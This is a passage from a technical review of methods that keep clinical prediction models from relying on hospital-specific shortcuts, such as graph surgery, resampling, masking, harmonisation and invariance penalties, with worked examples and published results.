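The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the developer calculates the right-hand side once for cancer and once for no cancer, then divides each result by their sum. The developer can estimate both factors from records that omit smoking. Aspirin still affects the prediction, because P(C | T, A) accounts for the pain it masks. The model loses only the information that a patient on aspirin probably smokes.

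### The example in numbers

In this invented example, 30% of patients smoke, and 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 15% of those without have chest pain. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, while a new hospital gives it to 10% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers. The table starts from 10,000 patients at each hospital. The last column shows the surgery calculation, which treats all 10,000 as if they took aspirin.

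| | Training hospital | New hospital | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers on aspirin | 2,400 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Non-smokers on aspirin | 700 | 2,800 | 7,000 |
| On aspirin, with cancer | 254 | 86 | 440 |
| On aspirin, without cancer | 2,846 | 3,014 | 9,560 |
| On aspirin, cancer and pain | 102 | 34 | 176 |
| On aspirin, pain but no cancer | 427 | 452 | 1,434 |
| Risk of cancer given aspirin and pain | 19% | 7% | 11% |

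For a patient with pain who takes aspirin, the ordinary model predicts a 19% risk at both hospitals. That is correct at the training hospital, but the true risk at the new one is only 7%. The graph surgery model predicts 11% at both, which is too low at the first and too high at the second, because the true risk still depends on the prescribing policy and the prediction no longer does. Its prediction is exactly right only at a hospital where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking.

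Prescribing has to change a lot before graph surgery predicts better than the ordinary model for this patient. If 10% of non-smokers still take aspirin at the new hospital, the ordinary model is more accurate until the share of smokers taking it falls from 80% to about 26%.

To measure how much surgery loses over all patients, we also need the frequency of pain without aspirin. Suppose it is 70% in patients with cancer and 20% in those without. The ordinary model then has an AUC of 0.76 at the training hospital and 0.72 at the new one. Surgery has an AUC of 0.74 at both, and the pruned model, which gives everyone the same risk, has 0.5. Compared with the ordinary model, surgery therefore loses 0.02 in AUC at the training hospital and gains nearly as much at the new one. It loses more in calibration at the training hospital, where it gives patients with pain a risk of 11% instead of the correct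 19% if they take aspirin, and 14% instead of 9% if they don't.

Surgery can also handle a cancer rate that varies between hospitals for unrecorded reasons, whereas pruning always fails in this case. The selection node then points at T, so surgery deletes P(T) as well, leaving only P(C | T, A). For the patient with pain on aspirin, this gives 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or 73%. That figure is not the patient's risk of cancer, because it treats cancer and no cancer as equally common beforehand. Multiplying its odds by the local odds of cancer, as in recalibration for prevalence, brings it back to 11% at a hospital where 4.4% of patients have cancer.

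### The general algorithm

For larger graphs, Subbaswamy and colleagues give an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Mark as mutable every recorded variable whose mechanism has a selection node. If the node points at an unrecorded variable, mark the recorded variables that it affects.
2. For every subset of the other predictors, write down the distribution of the target given that subset, with the mutable variables set by intervention.
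3. Check whether the training records determine this distribution. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, reads the answer off the graph and, where possible, returns a formula without any interventions in it.
4. Fit the parts of each formula with any type of model, and choose the formula with the lowest error on held-out records from the training sites.

If the target is mutable, the algorithm intervenes on it as well. It searches every subset of the candidate predictors, so with 20 candidates it has to check about a million formulas.

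Step 3 matters because unrecorded causes can make the effect of an intervention impossible to calculate. If smoking also caused chest pain by another route, the records would not be enough to separate the effect of aspirin on pain from the effect of smoking. The algorithm would then use the average risk instead, as pruning does.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns only stable models, and that if it finds none, no stable surgery model exists. Every pruned model is also a surgery model, so surgery works wherever pruning does. Their later unifying framework adds a level above surgery. Models at this level use counterfactual values, such as the pain a patient would have had without aspirin. They can be stable where surgery finds no stable model, but the training data may not be enough to estimate the counterfactual values.

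All these proofs assume that the graph is correct, and the aspirin graph may be wrong. Smokers are prone to heart disease, which causes chest pain, so the graph probably needs an arrow from smoking to pain. A developer who omits that arrow will treat P(C | T, A) as fixed when it depends on how many aspirin users smoke. With the figures above, 76% of cancer-free aspirin users at the training hospital smoke, compared with 9% at the new one. The model would again depend on the prescribing policy, through the pain frequencies, and the algorithm would not detect the error.

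### Stable does not always mean safest

Step 4 chooses among stable models by their average error at the training sites, but that may be the wrong criterion for a new site. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that a surgery model using all the stable predictors can have a larger worst-case error than one using fewer. In the paper's counterexample, the target affects a mutable variable, and both affect a third variable.

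The aspirin example takes this form if doctors prescribe aspirin because of the cancer itself, and the surgery formula stays the same. At a hospital that gave aspirin to every patient with cancer and to nobody else, pain would occur in 40% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others, making it weaker evidence of cancer than the formula implies. With the same invented figures, the surgery formula has a mean squared error of 0.0426 at this hospital, compared with 0.0421 for predicting 4.4% for everyone. Ignoring pain is therefore slightly safer in the worst case.

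Liu and colleagues prove that using the whole stable set is optimal if the target has no direct effect on any stable variable downstream of one of its mutable effects. Where this condition fails, they train a network to find the most damaging behaviour of the mutable variables, then choose the predictors that best limit the damage. When they tried this on a score of everyday functioning in Alzheimer's disease, the validation loss that surgery uses did not track the largest error across patient groups, but their own estimate did. Their theory assumes that the records include every common cause, so it does not cover the version of the example with unrecorded smoking.

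### How surgery did in tests

Subbaswamy and colleagues first simulated the aspirin graph with continuous variables, varying the strength of the link between smoking and aspirin. They compared surgery with ordinary regression and with causal transfer learning, a pruning method that tests which sets of predictors are stable across the training sites. They gave regression and transfer learning 1,000 records from each of ten sites but gave surgery the records of only one site. They repeated the procedure 500 times, with 100 test sites each time.

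Surgery's error stayed low and steady. Ordinary regression did best near the training sites, but its error grew quickly further away. Only the empty set of predictors is stable, yet causal transfer learning selected all the predictors in 70% of the runs, so ten training sites were often too few to reveal the instability. The test strongly favoured surgery, because it was given the true graph and the link ranged from −100 to 100 at the test sites but mostly lay between −2 and 2 at the training sites.

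They then used 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme, for which the true graph is unknown. They predicted rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, wind and humidity, and assumed that the mechanisms behind temperature, wind and humidity change with the season. For each of two years, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. They also tried anchor regression, which protects a model against changes up to a size that the developer sets. The table gives the mean squared errors, and the averages in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

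| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
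| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |
| Average | 33.9 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 34.7 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases and was clearly worse than ordinary regression in two. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe it as competitive and note that it tends to win where ordinary regression does badly, which they identify as seasons 3 and 4 of each year. Surgery won three of those four cases but had the largest error in the table in the other. But ordinary regression's four largest errors were all in year 2, and surgery beat it in only one of those cases. On average, surgery had lower error than the pruning method and slightly higher error than ordinary regression.

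These results favour surgery over plain exclusion when pruning would remove most of the useful predictors and experts trust the graph. They don't show that surgery beats an ordinary model when sites differ only moderately. Anchor regression probably did well here because the seasons differ by limited amounts. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extends this protection against limited shifts to cases where the records contain only a noisy proxy for the variable that shifts. The protection then covers a smaller range of shifts than it would if the variable itself were recorded, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much smaller.

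### Correcting the predictor itself

Another way to keep the stable part is to remove the unstable part from each value. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), the forerunner of surgery, does this by splitting a variable in the graph. If aspirin lowers a pain score by 2 points, the developer adds 2 points to the score of everyone who takes it, to estimate what their score would have been without aspirin. The method needs the full causal graph, and the paper implements it only for additive effects.

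Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, asks for less. His method is for targets that cause the predictors, as diseases cause symptoms, and it needs only a list of the variables that disturb the relation. Suppose a phone measures how people walk, and a movement score follows

score = 4 × Parkinson's + 0.1 × age + noise,

where Parkinson's is 1 for people with the disease and 0 for others. The developer estimates both weights from the training records by regressing the score on disease and age together, then subtracts 0.1 × age from everyone's score. A 70-year-old's score of 12 becomes 5. Correcting a new patient requires only the patient's age, not the diagnosis.

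Regressing the score on age alone, a common way to correct for age, would subtract too much. Suppose half the people in the sample are 70 and half are 40, and 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger have Parkinson's. The average score is 10.2 in the older group and 4.8 in the younger, a difference of 0.18 per year of age. Nearly half of that difference comes from the disease, so subtracting the full 0.18 per year would remove some of the disease signal. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) avoids this by including the target in the regression.

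Some developers correct only the training data, for instance by matching patients and healthy people by age. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) shows that this isn't enough. The model may have learned the right weights, but a new person's uncorrected score still contains 0.1 × age. If the healthy people are older than the patients, age raises the healthy people's scores more than the patients'. In a simulation that gradually reversed the link between the target and the confounding variable, the error stayed constant only when the researchers corrected the test records too.

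Another test of the method used real phone recordings, with movement features that a neural network had learned for a Parkinson's competition. The model was trained on 2,933 records, then tested on 901 with the same link between age and disease and on 900 with the link reversed. Across 100 such splits, performance dropped much less between the two tests when both training and test records were corrected than when the training records alone were corrected or rebalanced. When the link had not changed, every correction did worse than no correction because the model could no longer use the link.

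This kind of correction is better than exclusion when the new site records the disturbing variable, the variable affects the predictor in the same way everywhere, and the effect is close to linear. Age often meets these conditions, but a hospital's own effect does not, because the training data can't be used to estimate what a new hospital adds to the score. Subtracting the effect of age also makes most sense when the link between age and disease comes from how researchers recruited people. If age raises the risk in the same way at every site, including age as a predictor keeps more information.

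### Building new predictors from unstable ones

The methods so far assume that the records contain the variable that causes the instability. Medical records may contain only proxies, such as blood markers, that reflect several hidden conditions at once. *Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) sorts proxies by the hidden variables they reflect. A good proxy reflects a variable through which site differences affect the target, so including the proxy partly blocks that influence. A bad proxy reflects an effect of the target whose mechanism varies between sites. That effect is a collider, so including the proxy opens a path between the site and the target. An ambiguous proxy reflects hidden variables of both kinds.

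The developer extracts the good part of an ambiguous proxy by training a helper model to predict a good proxy from it, then passing the helper's output to the main model. The developer must train the helper separately on records with the target and records without it. Within each group, the good proxy is unrelated to the unstable hidden variable, so the unstable part cannot improve the prediction and the helper learns not to use it. The proof assumes that the two parts of the ambiguous proxy can be separated, which Mazaheri and colleagues call their strongest assumption.

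They tested this on census records from nine American states, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained the models on 2019 data and tested them on 2021 data, after the pandemic had changed commuting and enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Education was the stable predictor. One helper model predicted education from commuting time and Medicaid status among high earners, and another did the same among low earners. The main model used both predictions and each person's actual education.

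Average accuracy in 2021 was 0.698 with the engineered predictors, 0.692 with education alone and 0.688 with all three original predictors. The engineered predictors beat education alone in six states, tied in one and lost in two, but all three original predictors did best in four states. The gains are small, and the researchers chose these three predictors to make the effect of including or excluding one easy to see.

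Sometimes an unstable proxy is worth keeping as it is. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates a target with two causes, only one of which is recorded, and a proxy for the other. For example, a hospital's data might include patients' ages but only prescriptions for nicotine patches as a sign of smoking. Changes in either cause never made the proxy harmful, and a change in the unrecorded cause's average level could only make it more useful. Excluding the proxy was better only after a large change in the proxy's own mechanism, such as the hospital starting to give the patches to everyone. Whether to exclude a proxy therefore depends on which mechanism is likely to change, and by how much.

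*CAFE* (2026), which automatically constructs new predictors, uses causal knowledge still more loosely. It groups variables by how directly they appear to cause the target and favours the more direct ones, but excludes none. It assumes that the mechanism producing the target stays the same across sites.

### Fitting a term for each site and averaging it out

A developer can also include the site in the model, so that the model doesn't use other predictors as proxies for differences between sites. In the earlier dataset from hospitals A and B, a report phrase raised the predicted risk from 11% to 36% only because it indicated the hospital. If the regression includes the hospital, the phrase gets a weight of zero.

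For a new film, the developer calculates the risk as if it came from A and again as if it came from B, and averages the two according to each hospital's share of the training data:

P(T | X) = Σ P(T | X, site) × P(site),

where X is the predictors and the sum runs over the training sites. For a film from anywhere, this gives (1,000 × 10% + 200 × 50%)/1,200, or 17%, with or without the phrase. The prediction still needs correcting for the prevalence at a new hospital.

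Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, tested the method by detecting mentions of drug abuse in 4,405 extracts from clinical notes. Of the extracts from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, 41.1% were positive. The rest came from intensive care patients in the public MIMIC database, and 19.8% of those were positive. This gap probably reflects how the researchers who built the collection sampled the notes. Ding and colleagues multiplied the site columns by 10 before fitting. This let the columns have a strong effect with small weights, which matters because logistic regression usually penalises large ones.

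They trained models on samples with 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes positive. In the test samples, they moved positive notes from one source to the other while keeping the overall share of positive notes constant. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most positive notes with few false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect model. With single words as predictors, the adjusted model stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the ordinary one ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

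The benefit depended on the direction of the change. When more of the positive notes came from MIMIC than in training, the adjusted models eventually scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher than the unadjusted ones. When even more came from Washington, the adjusted models scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower. This is unsurprising because clues to a note's source then predict drug abuse even better than in training, and the adjustment stops the model from using them.

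*Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with text representations from pretrained language models. With Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, the adjustment cut the rate at which performance changed with the shift, from 0.035 to 0.005 in one setting. With the much larger Llama 2, it made little difference.

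A site term works better than exclusion when many predictors each carry a slight trace of the site, as the words in notes do, and nobody could list the ones to drop. It works only for differences seen between the training sites. Both studies tested on the same two sources they had trained on, so they show that a site term protects against a new mix of patients at known sites. A third hospital may use its own phrases, which the model has not been trained to handle.

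The method also needs cases and non-cases at each site. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* describes a voice dataset in which all 62 Canadian participants had Parkinson's disease, while the American participants included people without it. No regression can separate the effects of country and disease in the Canadian recordings. In a comparison that had already limited the age range, restricting the analysis to American participants lowered the AUC from 0.787 to 0.726. The paper recommends giving more weight to the lower figure.

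## Removing site traces from images and other raw data

A developer can exclude a predictor from a table by deleting its column. An image contains only pixel values, so it has no scanner column to delete, and the same pixels may reflect both the disease and the scanner. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that choosing a stable set of predictors suits inputs with a clear meaning, but not pixels.

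Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, distinguish marks that staff add to an image, such as text and rulers, from the overall "style" that a hospital's scanners and protocols give it. A developer can cover the marks, but can't cover the style because it affects the whole image.

Makar and colleagues draw this situation as the graph disease → visible signs → image ← site, with disease and site also associated. A shortcut requires both this association and the arrow from site to image, so a team can try to weaken either one. Before training, collecting and resampling records weaken the association, while masking and harmonisation weaken the arrow. Penalties, adversarial removal and disentanglement do not change the images. They act during training, on the numbers that the network computes from each image.

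### Before training: collecting cases and non-cases at the same sites

A team that is still gathering data can ask every hospital for the same proportion of films from patients with and without the disease. Recognising the hospital then doesn't help a network predict the disease, and the team doesn't have to find the site traces first. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, DeGrave and colleagues showed that careful curation can improve performance on outside data even when it shrinks the dataset.

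This assumes that disease and traces are linked only through the choice of hospital. In the earlier chest X-ray diagram, they are also linked because sicker patients get the portable machine. The team would therefore need cases and non-cases from each machine, labelled by the same rule. Balanced collection also does not ensure that a network will work on unfamiliar equipment. The Spanish COVID-19 detector was trained on perfectly balanced data but did no better than chance on one new machine.

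### Before training: resampling

If the data already exist, the team can make the disease equally common at every site by repeating some records and dropping others. Weighting the records has the same effect on average, although the weights only come into play during training. Makar and colleagues give each record the weight

P(target) × P(site) / P(target and site).

The earlier dataset from hospitals A and B held 1,200 films, a sixth of them from infected patients:

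| | Films | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, infected | 100 | 1.67 | 167 |
| Hospital A, uninfected | 900 | 0.93 | 833 |
| Hospital B, infected | 100 | 0.33 | 33 |
| Hospital B, uninfected | 100 | 1.67 | 167 |

After weighting, the infected share is 16.7% at both hospitals instead of 10% and 50%, and B's watermark no longer predicts infection. The predicted risks from a model trained on the weighted data still need recalibrating to each hospital's real prevalence.

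Resampling, which repeats the rare kinds of image during training, works well in tests. The February 2026 benchmark in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays. The researchers chose the training X-rays so that 95% followed one pattern, with effusion in one sex and no effusion in the other. On test X-rays with the pattern reversed, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.46, and resampling raised this to 0.84. The shortcut was the patient's sex rather than the site, but the procedure would be the same for two hospitals.

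Resampling can give a few records a lot of influence. If 95% of films follow the shortcut pattern, each rare film has to appear about 19 times as often as each common one, which magnifies any oddity in the rare films by the same factor. Makar and colleagues note that weighting removes the shortcut given unlimited data but makes the results erratic in small samples. Resampling also can balance only recorded variables. It worked in the engineered-prevalence experiment by Zech and colleagues because they knew which hospital every film came from.

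### Before training: cropping and masking

When the trace is a visible mark, the team can crop it out, cover it or paint over it with plausible background. This assumes that the mark carries no useful information about the disease and that the site does not affect the image in any other way.

Lin and colleagues painted over the text and measuring marks that sonographers had added to 3,775 ultrasound images from late pregnancy. These marks differ between views of the head, abdomen, thigh bone and cervix, and they are absent during a live scan, when a network might be used to outline the organs. A network trained on the marked images was less accurate on test images with the marks painted over. Its overlap with the experts' outlines fell by 2 to 6 points out of 100, depending on the view.

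The researchers then trained a new network on painted-over images and ran it and the original network on 110 videos in which a sonographer froze the picture and added marks. They compared each network's outlines before and after the marks appeared. The picture underneath had not changed, so any difference came from the marks. Average agreement was 82 to 95 points for the original network and 95 to 99 for the new one. This comparison measures consistency, not accuracy.

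Masking has to happen before training, because a network that has learned to rely on a mark may not unlearn it. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five chest findings and stamped symbols on about 90% of their training films. The symbol matched the finding nine times out of ten. Palepu and Beam then trained the network further on a small set of unmarked films from another collection. It still had an average AUC of 0.992 when the symbols appeared on test films with the finding, and 0.012 when they appeared on films without it. A network that had first learned to match films with their written reports relied on the symbols less, with AUCs of 0.897 and 0.648. They acknowledge that the link between symbol and finding was stronger than most real ones.

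The main problem with masking site traces is that it leaves so much behind. The NIH films would have been recognisable even without their metal token. A mask can also identify the site itself, as when the team puts a black box over hospital A's watermark and hospital B's images have no watermark to cover. The team should therefore process every image the same way, whatever its source.

Cropping can even create a new shortcut. In a public collection of skin photographs that Lin and colleagues used, the lesion is usually in the middle. Many networks add a border of zeros around an image while processing it, which makes pixels near the edge recognisable. Those pixels almost never belonged to a lesion in training, so the network learned to treat them as background and missed lesions near the edge. Training on randomly chosen quarters of the photographs solved this.

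Free text allows a similar treatment. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses the graph from Makar and colleagues for cases such as predicting a person's occupation from a biography, where names and pronouns reveal gender. A language model rewrites only the words that express the shortcut. This happens at prediction time, so the method suits models that a team cannot retrain. The developer must know the shortcut in advance, and a hospital's writing habits are harder to list than pronouns.

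### Before training: harmonisation

Harmonisation adjusts the brightness, contrast or colour of images so that those from different sites look alike. No one has to identify particular marks, but it relies on the site affecting only the properties being adjusted, which is rarely the case. In the tissue slides that Howard and colleagues studied, a network could still recognise the hospital after standard colour correction. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, likewise says that such methods reduce colour differences but leave hospital cues in the features a network extracts.

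Harmonisation can also remove part of the disease signal. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners, and that clear lungs have a brightness of 100 and lungs with pneumonia 120. If 34% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 1% at the other, the average brightnesses are 106.8 and 100.2. Matching the averages takes 6.6 points off every film from the first hospital, a third of the difference that pneumonia makes. Clear lungs now also look different at the two hospitals. The team can avoid this by calculating the correction from patients without the disease, or from a test object scanned on every machine.

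Scanning the same specimen on several machines is better still, because any difference between the images must then come from the machines. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, the 2026 review of pretrained medical networks, describes ScanGen, a method that uses such repeat scans. During training, a small extra network learns to bring a pretrained network's outputs for the same tissue closer together. In predicting a mutation in the cancer gene EGFR, ScanGen raised the AUC from 0.738 to 0.768 and reduced the variation in predictions between scanners, relative to the average prediction, from 0.389 to 0.121. The main test covered several scanners but no new institution.

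### During training: penalties based on the graph

Makar and colleagues combine the weights above with a penalty. In their graph, once the weights have removed the association between disease and site, the visible signs of disease are independent of the site. A network that uses only those signs should therefore produce internal numbers with the same distribution at every site. The training procedure minimises

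weighted prediction error + α × (difference between sites)²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The network needs the site label during training but not when doctors use it.

Without the weights, the penalty discourages correct predictions. A perfect detector flags 10% of hospital A's films and 50% of hospital B's, and the unweighted penalty counts this difference as dependence on the hospital. Flagging 10% at both would mean missing 80 of B's 100 infected patients, and flagging 50% at both would mean 400 false alarms at A. With the weights, the infected share is the same at both hospitals, so a perfect detector incurs no penalty.

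Makar and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, again with sex as the shortcut. In training, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives average AUCs from five runs.

| Training method | Link as in training | Link removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best once the link was gone, but it still lost 0.10. A network whose predictions did not depend on sex should have lost nothing. The ordinary network's results varied a lot between runs, so its two figures are rough.

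The proofs assume that the disease does not influence the site label and that the visible signs can be fully recovered from the image. The first assumption fails if the label records which machine took the image and sicker patients get the portable one. The weights would still balance the machines, but the proofs would not cover this case.

The method also requires the developer to name the shortcut. This is easier for sites than for most shortcuts because the hospital itself can be the label. A penalty on the hospital covers every difference between the training hospitals, including those the developer has not noticed. DeGrave and colleagues warned that a network may switch to another cue when it can no longer use the first, which a penalty on a single cue would not prevent.

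The original version handles one label with two values. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, extend it to many labels of any kind, such as camera type, age and medical history. They first choose which labels matter, discarding any label that gives no information about the target once the other labels are known. They keep a remaining label only if the image carries information about it beyond what the target and the other labels explain.

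Such tests are unreliable on raw pixels, so Zheng and Makar first train a network to predict the labels from the image and then test its predictions. In a bird-recognition task with two planted shortcuts among 12 labels, their method identified exactly those two in all ten runs. Testing the pixels directly found both in only one run.

The effect on medical images was smaller. They trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs with black patches added as a shortcut. When the link between patches and disease was reversed, the AUC was 0.72 with their method and 0.69 with ordinary training. This gain of 0.03 is about the size of its standard error, although they write that their approach "vastly outperforms" the others here.

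Penalising differences between hospitals can improve accuracy at hospitals that supplied no training data, though by less than at hospitals that did. The 2026 review reports a study by Vardi and colleagues, who used such a penalty when adapting a pathology network called UNI for lung cancer. Accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 81.6% to 83.8% at hospitals left out of training. When the researchers used unlabelled slides from the target hospital, it rose from 78.8% to 84.9%.

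### During training: adversarial removal

Adversarial removal replaces the fixed measure of difference with a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to recognise the hospital from the network's internal numbers. Each training step improves the adversary and also changes the internal numbers to increase the adversary's errors, while keeping them useful for predicting the disease. The developer discards the adversary after training.

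The 2026 review cites a result for this method, again with UNI. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The result comes from Zhang, whose own table rounds these figures to two decimal places. Zhang used 20 breast cancer slides from each of four hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas, all from white women aged 60 to 79 so that the patients would be similar. The task was to tell two types of breast cancer apart in 4,029 small patches of tissue. UNI stayed fixed, and Zhang trained only a small network on its output.

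The disease AUC fell by no more than 0.02 in any of the 11 networks Zhang tested. Hospital information was removed less consistently. For Phikon-v2, the network from which the hospital was easiest to predict, the hospital AUC fell from 0.99 to only 0.76.

These are good results for suppressing the trace, but they do not show that the networks work better at other hospitals, because Zhang did not test them on data from an unseen one. The study also aimed to balance cancer types and hospitals, so removing the hospital trace was unlikely to harm diagnosis. A low adversary score may only mean that this particular classifier failed to identify the hospital, so the removal needs a separate test.

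### During training: disentanglement

Disentanglement splits the network's internal numbers into two parts. The network predicts the disease from the first part and the site from the second, and a penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the two parts. The second part can therefore hold the site information, and doctors use only the disease predictions from the first.

The February 2026 benchmark compared several versions with rebalancing and adversarial removal. Besides the chest X-rays, it used retinal scans, where the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. The AUCs below are for test images with the shortcut reversed. The "recovered" columns show how often a simple classifier could identify the shortcut from the numbers used to predict the disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

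| Method | Effusion AUC | Sex recovered | Drusen AUC | Filter recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
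| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.84 | 50% | 0.97 | 54% |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence and are zero only when the two parts are independent. On the chest films, neither did noticeably better than rebalancing alone, and adversarial removal did worse. On the retinal scans, disentanglement with rebalancing added 0.07 to 0.08. Rebalancing is also the simplest method, so a team should try it first.

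Distance correlation did little for the chest films until the researchers rebalanced them. This fits Makar and colleagues' argument that if effusion and sex are correlated in the training data, two parts that predict them correctly cannot be independent. Mutual information worked without rebalancing, which the argument does not explain. Training with it on the chest films took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

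The benchmark also tried MMD, and without rebalancing the effusion AUC was only 0.49. But it used MMD to compare the distributions of the two parts, which can be identical even when the parts depend completely on each other. Makar and colleagues use MMD to compare the same numbers between groups of patients, so this result is little evidence for or against their penalty.

All these figures come from experiments with an extreme link between target and shortcut, and the benefits shrank when the link was weaker. On the retinal scans, the methods helped only once about 90% of the training images with the filter showed drusen. On the chest films, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Prevalence usually differs less than this between hospitals, so developers should expect smaller gains, except in pooled datasets like the early COVID-19 collections.

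### When site and disease coincide

If every infected patient comes from one hospital and every uninfected patient from another, no method can separate the effects of infection from those of the hospital using the data alone. A network that detects cloudy lungs may give the same answer for every training film as one that detects the first hospital's scanner. Resampling has no uninfected films from the first hospital to repeat, and the weighting formula divides by zero. A penalty or an adversary that removed all trace of the hospital would also remove the signs of infection.

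Makar and colleagues rule this case out by assuming overlap, which means that every combination of target and site that would occur if the two were unrelated also occurs in the training data. Zheng and Makar add that, without strong assumptions or more data, no learning-based method can generalise to groups for which overlap fails.

Outside knowledge can help a little. A radiologist knows that a watermark is not a sign of infection, so the team can mask it even when it matches the disease perfectly, but they can't do this for traces that nobody can see. The remedy is to obtain some of the missing films, which can be a small share of the total. In the benchmark, rebalancing worked although only 5% of the chest films broke the pattern.

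Overlap gets harder to achieve as the number of labels grows. Ten hospitals, five types of machine, two sexes and a yes-or-no diagnosis make 200 combinations, many of which will be empty in a typical dataset. This is the practical reason for Zheng and Makar's selection step, which makes overlap necessary only for the labels that matter.

### When invariance removes the disease

The opposite danger is removing real signs of disease because the disease looks different at different sites. Suppose infected patients arrive later in the illness at hospital B than at hospital A, so that 80% of them have dense clouding of the lungs at B, compared with 40% at A. Uninfected patients never have it. After weighting, 16.7% of patients at each hospital are infected, but dense clouding appears in 13.3% of B's films and 6.7% of A's. A penalty on differences between hospitals pushes the network to ignore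 dense clouding, although it is a reliable sign of infection at both.

In the graph, this is an arrow from site to visible signs, which Makar and colleagues assume does not exist. The 2026 review warns of the same problem in pathology and radiology generally. Scanner, stain and hospital may correlate with severity, referral routes or how visible a lesion is, so forcing a network to ignore them may remove a shortcut, a real signal or both. The 0.02 drop in disease AUC in Zhang's results could be a small example of this, but it is within the variation between test rounds.

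If the stage of illness is recorded, the team can balance the hospitals by stage as well as by diagnosis, which removes the difference in clouding before the penalty applies. If the stage isn't recorded, a weaker penalty is safer, although the network will keep more of the site trace.

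## Checking that the shortcut is gone

Part of a shortcut can remain after exclusion, either because the causal graph lacked a path or because some of the trace is still in the data. A developer can check for this in six ways. The first three need only the training records, while the others need outside data or altered images. A model can pass any one of these checks and still use a shortcut.

### Predicting the site from the remaining inputs

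The developer trains a second model to identify the site from the inputs that the main model still uses, then compares its accuracy with always guessing the largest site. If a powerful classifier does no better than guessing, the main model has little site information to exploit. The same result from a simple classifier is weaker evidence, because a larger network might detect site information that the simple one missed.

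Images will rarely pass, given how easily networks recognised the hospital in the pneumonia study. Tables often fail for harmless reasons. For example, age helps to identify a hospital with older patients, but it belongs in the model. The check is therefore most useful for finding predictors that the developer overlooked. If the site model depends mostly on which laboratory values are missing, the developer should go back to the graph and look at how each hospital orders tests.

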